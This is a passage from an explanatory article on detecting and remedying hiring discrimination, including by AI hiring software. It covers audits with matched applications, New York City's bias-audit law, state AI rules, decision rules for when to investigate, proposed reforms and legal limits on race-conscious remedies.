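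Data on race, sex or age was often missing. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over its pricing in 2007, it couldn't notify the affected customers directly because it didn't record their race. Investigators can estimate race from a person's surname and neighborhood, and Meta's settlement uses a version of this method. But the method misclassifies some people, which adds uncertainty to any measured gap.

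Investigators with full records can also clear a company. After customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits, New York's financial regulator examined the issuing bank's lending data. The bank could explain each contested decision by factors such as income and debt, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. In contrast, applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union over mortgage denials could cite an analysis of public mortgage data before seeing any of the credit union's internal records.

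Software can also be biased because it uses a biased score from another system. SafeRent's score depended partly on credit scores, which are lower on average for Black and Hispanic applicants. An investigator who tested SafeRent's software by changing only names would have missed this effect. Gaebler and colleagues had a related problem when they removed names and pronouns from their teaching applications, because the models could still often infer a candidate's race and sex. The gaps in selection rates between real applicants changed little.

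Finally, companies change their software. Unless someone has kept the version that rejected an applicant, an investigator may have to reconstruct it from old code and logs. That undermines the replicability that Kim and Eisler value.

### What outsiders can't see

Applicants rarely know whether software scored them, or which software did. Mary Louis knew because federal law requires a landlord who rejects someone based on a screening report to name the company that supplied it. An employer that scores applicants with its own hiring software usually gives them no comparable notice.

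Researchers can pay to query a general-purpose model, but they usually can't query the product an employer has built with it. Even a vendor's demonstration account may have different settings from the employer's. For example, one employer might use a score to reject applicants automatically, while another uses it only to sort them.

The effect of a difference in scores also depends on how people use them. Suppose software gives Black applicants slightly lower scores, and 500 people apply for one job. Even a tiny difference could decide whose applications are read if the recruiter reads only the top 20, but it would affect nobody if the recruiter reads all 500 and ignores the scores. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of real candidates favored Black and Hispanic applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but favored white applicants when a 4 was enough, though these estimates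 were imprecise.

An auditor who sends matched applications to the employer measures the combined effect of the software and the recruiter. To learn which of them caused a gap between groups, the auditor also needs the software's scores.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If an employer justifies its software, the plaintiff's remaining option is to propose a less discriminatory alternative. Kim and Eisler consider such alternatives routine because a developer can remove an input or retrain the model on different data. Barocas and Pauline Kim, two of the scholars skeptical of how the law handles software, have since co-written *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). It argues that many equally accurate models usually exist for the same task, so some will probably discriminate less.

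A developer can search for one fairly easily, but a rejected applicant can't. According to Cen and colleagues, few plaintiffs can afford the computing power and data needed to train a model comparable to a large commercial one, and a company asked for its training data or model may say that both are trade secrets.

Cen and colleagues propose a way to prove that a better model exists without building it. Their method describes each model by its prediction error and the gap between two groups' selection rates. For any given gap, there is a lowest achievable error. If the employer's model has a higher error than the minimum for its gap, a different model could predict equally well with a smaller gap.

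Finding this limit normally requires training many large models, which costs even more than building one alternative. Cen and colleagues instead derived a formula for how the limit changes as models get larger and are trained on more data. A plaintiff could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and estimate the limit for a model as large as the employer's. The employer would have to provide a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

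Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data, with one measure of accuracy and one of fairness. The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable error, so it can suggest that a better model exists but can't rule one out. A judge might also hesitate to order an employer to adopt a model that nobody has built.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of certain hiring software before using it, and to repeat the audit every year. The auditor calculates the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, using either each group's selection rate or the share of the group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results.

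The law covers race and sex but not age or disability. It also doesn't require an employer to act on a gap. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgment. An employer can therefore avoid publishing anything by concluding that its recruiters make the real decisions.

Most employers have published nothing. Gaebler and colleagues cite a study that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or didn't use software that it covers. Employers whose software produces large gaps have the most reason not to publish.

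The city enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported in an audit of that enforcement that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but that deters few employers if the city rarely looks for violations.

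Even a published audit is limited evidence. The city's rules allow a vendor to pool data from many employers, so the result may not describe the company that posted it. The ratios also can't show whether names affect the scores. Auditors could test this with matched résumés, but the law doesn't require it.

### Other state rules

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used to make important decisions. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it.

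A Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim. Mills calls it the strictest such provision in the country. A plaintiff still has to discover the discrimination before bringing a claim.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

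California's rules, in force since October 2025, make employers keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. They also let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias. An investigator could use the stored data to compare selection rates even after the employer had replaced the software, but would need a lawsuit or an agency inquiry to get the data.

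## From a detected pattern to a remedy

Suppose an auditor sends 900 matched applications to a national retailer, which contacts 28% of applicants with white names and 20% of those with Black names. The gap is 2.8 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the invented applicants can't sue and the auditor can't order the retailer to do anything, so someone else has to act on the result.

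### What can happen next

The auditor could send the results to the EEOC, where any one commissioner can sign a charge. Staff could then subpoena the retailer's records and check whether real Black applicants also fared worse than similar white ones. They would want that evidence because Kline and colleagues consider it unclear whether an audit's statistics alone could win a disparate-treatment case. A large gap would help, since a review board in the Labor Department's case against Bank of America wrote that "the more severe the statistical disparity, the less additional evidence is needed". But commissioners signed only 17 charges in fiscal 2025, and they are not required to act on an outsider's results.

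A state attorney general or civil-rights agency could investigate under state law. It would probably have to run its own tests first, since 900 applications spread over 50 states is only 18 per state. Some attorneys general have a political incentive to take cases that the federal government won't, but their states spend little on this work. According to figures cited by Hamilton and Dixon, the ten states with the highest share of Black residents spent more than $230 per resident on police in 2015, 328 times what they spent on enforcing anti-discrimination laws (about 70 cents per resident).

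A private lawsuit needs a real applicant whom the retailer rejected. Her lawyer could describe the audit in the opening complaint, which would make her claim more plausible and help her reach discovery. She would still need evidence about her own case, because at these contact rates race explains only 10% of the cases in which a Black applicant gets no reply (8 of every 80). A class action would suit the evidence better because a finding of a pattern shifts the burden of proof to the employer. A large class also gives lawyers a reason to invest in the case. But many applicants will have signed class waivers. The applicant also has at most 300 days from her rejection to file a charge under Title VII, so an audit that takes a year to publish may come too late to help her.

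Anyone can warn the retailer privately without further proof. The retailer can then check its own records to find out which recruiters or branches are responsible. It may not know it has a problem, and Kline and colleagues suspected that the 23 companies they identified would be surprised to be on the list. A company that looks into a warning may fix the problem before anyone sues, but its findings could also become evidence against it. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on disparate impact has made employers' decisions about testing their own hiring even harder, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

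The auditor could also publish the retailer's name, as Kline and colleagues did in their report card. Researchers and journalists have professional reasons to publish and don't need a court's permission, though a company can sue over a false accusation.

### When to investigate

An auditor who investigates an employer may be troubling an innocent company, and one who doesn't may be leaving a guilty one alone. Kline and Walters turn this choice into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the employer discriminates, *c*₁ the cost of investigating an innocent employer and *c*₂ the cost of missing a guilty one. The expected cost of investigating is (1 − *p*)*c*₁, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pc*₂. Investigating is the better choice when

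*p* > *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Suppose the auditor considers a false accusation four times as bad as a miss, so *c*₁ is 4 and *c*₂ is 1. The auditor should then investigate only if the probability of discrimination is above 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. In Kline and Walters's simpler model, an employer that contacts two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants has a 62% probability of discriminating. Investigating it has an expected loss of 0.38 × 4, or 1.52, while leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.62, so the auditor should leave it alone. If the white applicants had weak résumés and the Black applicants strong ones, the probability would rise to 79%. The expected losses would then be 0.84 and 0.79, so the auditor should still leave the employer alone, but by a small margin.

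The threshold should depend on what the auditor plans to do. Privately requesting hiring records from an innocent company harms it much less than publishing its name does. If the auditor thinks a request to an innocent company is half as bad as missing one that discriminates, the threshold falls to one in three, and both employers should get a request. The auditor could keep the 80% threshold for publishing names.

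The rule doesn't specify how much harm each kind of error does, and a business owner and a rejected applicant would probably choose different numbers. It also works only if the auditor has time to investigate every employer above the threshold. An agency that opens a few dozen investigations a year also has to rank employers, either by how likely they are to discriminate at all or by how large their gaps seem to be. Ranking by likelihood fits the law better, because the law forbids any discrimination, but ranking by the size of the gap should help more applicants.

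In practice, it may hardly matter whether companies are chosen by how likely they are to discriminate or by the estimated size of their gaps. Kline and colleagues estimate that the 23 companies most likely to discriminate accounted for 37% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Choosing the 23 with the largest estimated gaps would raise that share to about 41%, while 23 chosen at random would account for about 21%.

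### Proposed reforms

The main proposals differ in who would have to look for discrimination:

| Proposal | Source | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Send fictitious applicants through decision software, and let testers sue | Kim and Eisler | Not to run the tests, but perhaps to let testers sue |
| Make users of decision software report outcomes by group | Kim and Eisler | A new regulation might be enough for employers |
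| Let regulators demand overall results from decision software | Kim and Eisler | Yes, for routine audits without a charge |
| Have agencies run matched tests on selected employers | Hamilton and Dixon | Perhaps not, though scholars dispute the EEOC's authority |
| Make employers check hiring software for bias before using it | Yang and Liu | Yes, in most states |

Kim and Eisler say that testing software requires no change to substantive law. That is true of sending the applications, but to get a remedy without a ruling or statute that helps testers, someone would still have to find a real applicant or persuade an agency to act.

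Companies use the EEO-1 form to report the makeup of their workforce. The reporting proposal would have them report their decisions about applicants too. Title VII lets the EEOC require reports from employers by regulation, so a future commission might try this without new legislation, but the current commission has proposed ending the EEO-1.

The third proposal would give regulators overall results but not source code, which should weaken companies' trade-secret objections. Existing rules require less. Kim and Eisler note that California requires risk assessments for some automated processing, but businesses must submit only summaries, not regular figures on outcomes by group.

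Hamilton and Dixon's proposal covers human recruiters too. They want federal, state and local agencies to use matched tests to find industries with serious discrimination, check whether enforcement programs work, and monitor companies that have settled. A state agency with the money could start this testing now.

Yang and Liu would put more of the work on employers, who would have to check hiring software in advance, disclose how it makes decisions, and collect data on their own practices. They also want Congress to provide the EEOC with at least double the budget it had under President Obama. Doubling the 2010 budget would bring it to more than $730 million, compared with $455 million in 2025.

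New York City's bias-audit law suggests that a duty to audit achieves little if nobody enforces it. *Do anti-discrimination policies work?*, a review by the economist Marie-Anne Valfort for IZA World of Labor, describes a French bill under which a national body would have tested employers on a large scale by sending them matched applications. Employers it caught discriminating would have had a fixed time to correct their practices, and the government could have publicly named any that didn't. The National Assembly passed the bill in 2023, but the Senate never took it up.

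Valfort thinks testing every employer is unrealistic. She suggests using a "risk dashboard" of warning signs, such as large pay gaps or coded language in job ads, to choose which employers to test. She also proposes that larger companies keep a register of all applicants, so that independent researchers can see who reaches each stage of hiring. A register would cover interviews and job offers, which tests with fictitious résumés miss. But real applicants differ in ways the register may not record, so matched tests would still give clearer evidence of why an employer treated two groups differently.

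### Do employers change their behavior?

Before Congress passed national laws, some US states had already banned discrimination and others hadn't. Researchers have compared how employment and pay changed in the two groups of states. The IZA World of Labor review finds that the results for employment vary:

- Bans on race discrimination had no clear effect on minority employment.
- Laws protecting disabled people were most often followed by lower employment among them.
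- Bans on age discrimination generally raised older workers' employment.

The laws more clearly improved pay for women and racial minorities who already had jobs. Like Donohue and Siegelman, Valfort thinks employers have less to fear when they turn people away than when they mistreat existing workers. But these studies don't compare the same law with and without monitoring, and other things differ too. Disability laws, for example, also require employers to pay for adjustments to the workplace.

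Studies of pay reporting come closer to testing monitoring itself. Several countries require only companies above a certain size to report the pay gap between men and women, so researchers can compare companies just above and below the cutoff. Among the five countries in the review, the gap narrowed in Canada, Denmark, Switzerland and the United Kingdom but not in Austria. In Denmark, Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2022) found that reporting cut the gap by about two percentage points, or 13%. Reporting did this mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay, as in most of the other countries, so a smaller gap didn't necessarily mean women earned more.

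Evidence from workplace safety suggests that publicity can improve compliance. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used that cutoff to estimate that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Publicity may work less well against discrimination, however, because a company can more easily see whether a machine lacks a guard than whether its recruiters favor white names.

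Publicity has also reduced racial bias in at least one setting. In 2007 the press widely reported a study showing that professional basketball referees called relatively more fouls on players of another race. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that the bias persisted until the coverage and then disappeared. But recruiters make their decisions in private, not in front of cameras as referees do.

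New York City's phone calls to landlords suggest that direct warnings may work too. But there is little direct evidence on whether auditing employers makes their later hiring fairer, and even Miller's study of federal contractors couldn't isolate the effect of audits.

Hamilton and Dixon argue that if employers knew agencies might test them, even employers that are never tested would discriminate less. This effect is plausible, but Hamilton and Dixon don't measure it.

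A company that wants to change also needs a method that works. Kline and colleagues cite a review that found little good evidence for training meant to reduce unconscious prejudice. Valfort reports better results from short training given to managers immediately before they make hiring or promotion decisions. She also recommends that managers follow skills test results unless they can justify an exception. In a study of 15 US companies, managers who overrode such results hired worse candidates.

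### Objections to auditing employers

Any large auditing program will flag some innocent companies. An agency can reduce the harm by repeating the test with new applications and letting the company respond before anyone publishes its name. This delays action against guilty employers, but the delay is short compared with most discrimination cases. Kline and colleagues suggest that a company that passes an audit could use the result to answer a discrimination charge.

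Employers could also learn to pass the test without treating real applicants better. A company might reply to everyone and then discriminate at the interview, or a software vendor might train its product to recognize matched résumés. Keeping the test's design secret helps for a while, but comparing the results with real applicants' outcomes is a better safeguard, because an employer can't make those outcomes look equal without changing whom it hires. An employer that passes every test but still rejects Black applicants far more often than white applicants with similar qualifications should be investigated further.

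Critics of disparate impact fear that measuring group outcomes leads to quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). This objection is weak against matched tests, because a company passes them by treating equally qualified applicants equally, whatever the racial makeup of its workforce. Hiring more Black workers wouldn't help it pass if its recruiters still favored white names.

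The objection is stronger against outcome reporting. A company that must publish selection rates by race could improve its figures by choosing some applicants for their race. Kim and Eisler reply that software's results can be measured and audited, which reduces the pressure for quotas at the detection stage. But a company can measure a disparity precisely and still remove it unlawfully. Regulators could lower this risk by keeping the figures confidential and using them only to decide which companies to test.

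Whoever controls an agency could also use audits selectively. An administration might test a thousand companies and then pursue only those that favor Black applicants, or only those that disfavor them. It might also target companies whose executives have criticized it. An agency could guard against this by choosing companies at random, setting its threshold in advance and testing for discrimination in both directions. States and private lawyers provide another check, although they also choose their targets.

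Frequent policy changes weaken deterrence even when nobody abuses the system. The June 2026 opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and a later administration could withdraw it. A company deciding whether to spend money on fairer hiring can't be sure which kinds of discrimination the government will pursue in four years.

### Limits on race-conscious remedies

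If a court finds that the retailer discriminated, it can order the company to compensate the people it wrongly rejected and offer them jobs. It can also require changes that apply to everyone, such as hiding names from recruiters, asking every applicant the same interview questions and accepting further tests. None of these remedies gives anyone an advantage because of race.

Reserving a share of jobs for Black applicants is much harder to justify. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a 29% nonwhite membership goal for a New York sheet-metal workers' union that had defied earlier orders to stop discriminating. The Court has since become far more hostile to such measures, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

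In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down a voting map that Louisiana had drawn to include a second mostly Black district. The majority wrote that the Court had previously accepted only two interests as strong enough to justify government discrimination by race: preventing serious danger in prisons and "remediating specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that violated the Constitution or a statute. The Court added compliance with the Voting Rights Act as a third, but only after reading that act narrowly, and it found that the act hadn't required the second district.

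A judge considering a race-conscious order against the retailer would probably look for specific, identified discrimination, even though *Callais* is about voting and the Constitution doesn't directly restrict private employers. An audit could help, because it concerns one employer's conduct rather than the effects of discrimination in society generally. But it would be weak support by itself, since it doesn't establish a violation or identify the real applicants who lost jobs.

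Employers that want to act voluntarily have less protection than they used to. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed some affirmative action plans under Title VII. The Justice Department now says later rulings have "fatally undercut" those decisions, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Lower courts must follow the 1979 and 1987 decisions until the Supreme Court overrules them, but a company that adopts a racial preference today risks a lawsuit from rejected white applicants and perhaps from the EEOC.

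Kim and Eisler recognize that auditing a company's software could create the same problem. An auditor may find a disparity that the company can correct only by considering race when it redesigns the software. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, so the company can't add points to Black applicants' scores. But it could remove an input for all applicants if that input, such as zip code, doesn't help predict performance.

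The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven discarding an exam after seeing who had passed, but said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to all races. An employer therefore has more freedom to fix its software before using it on real applicants than after telling some of them they qualified.
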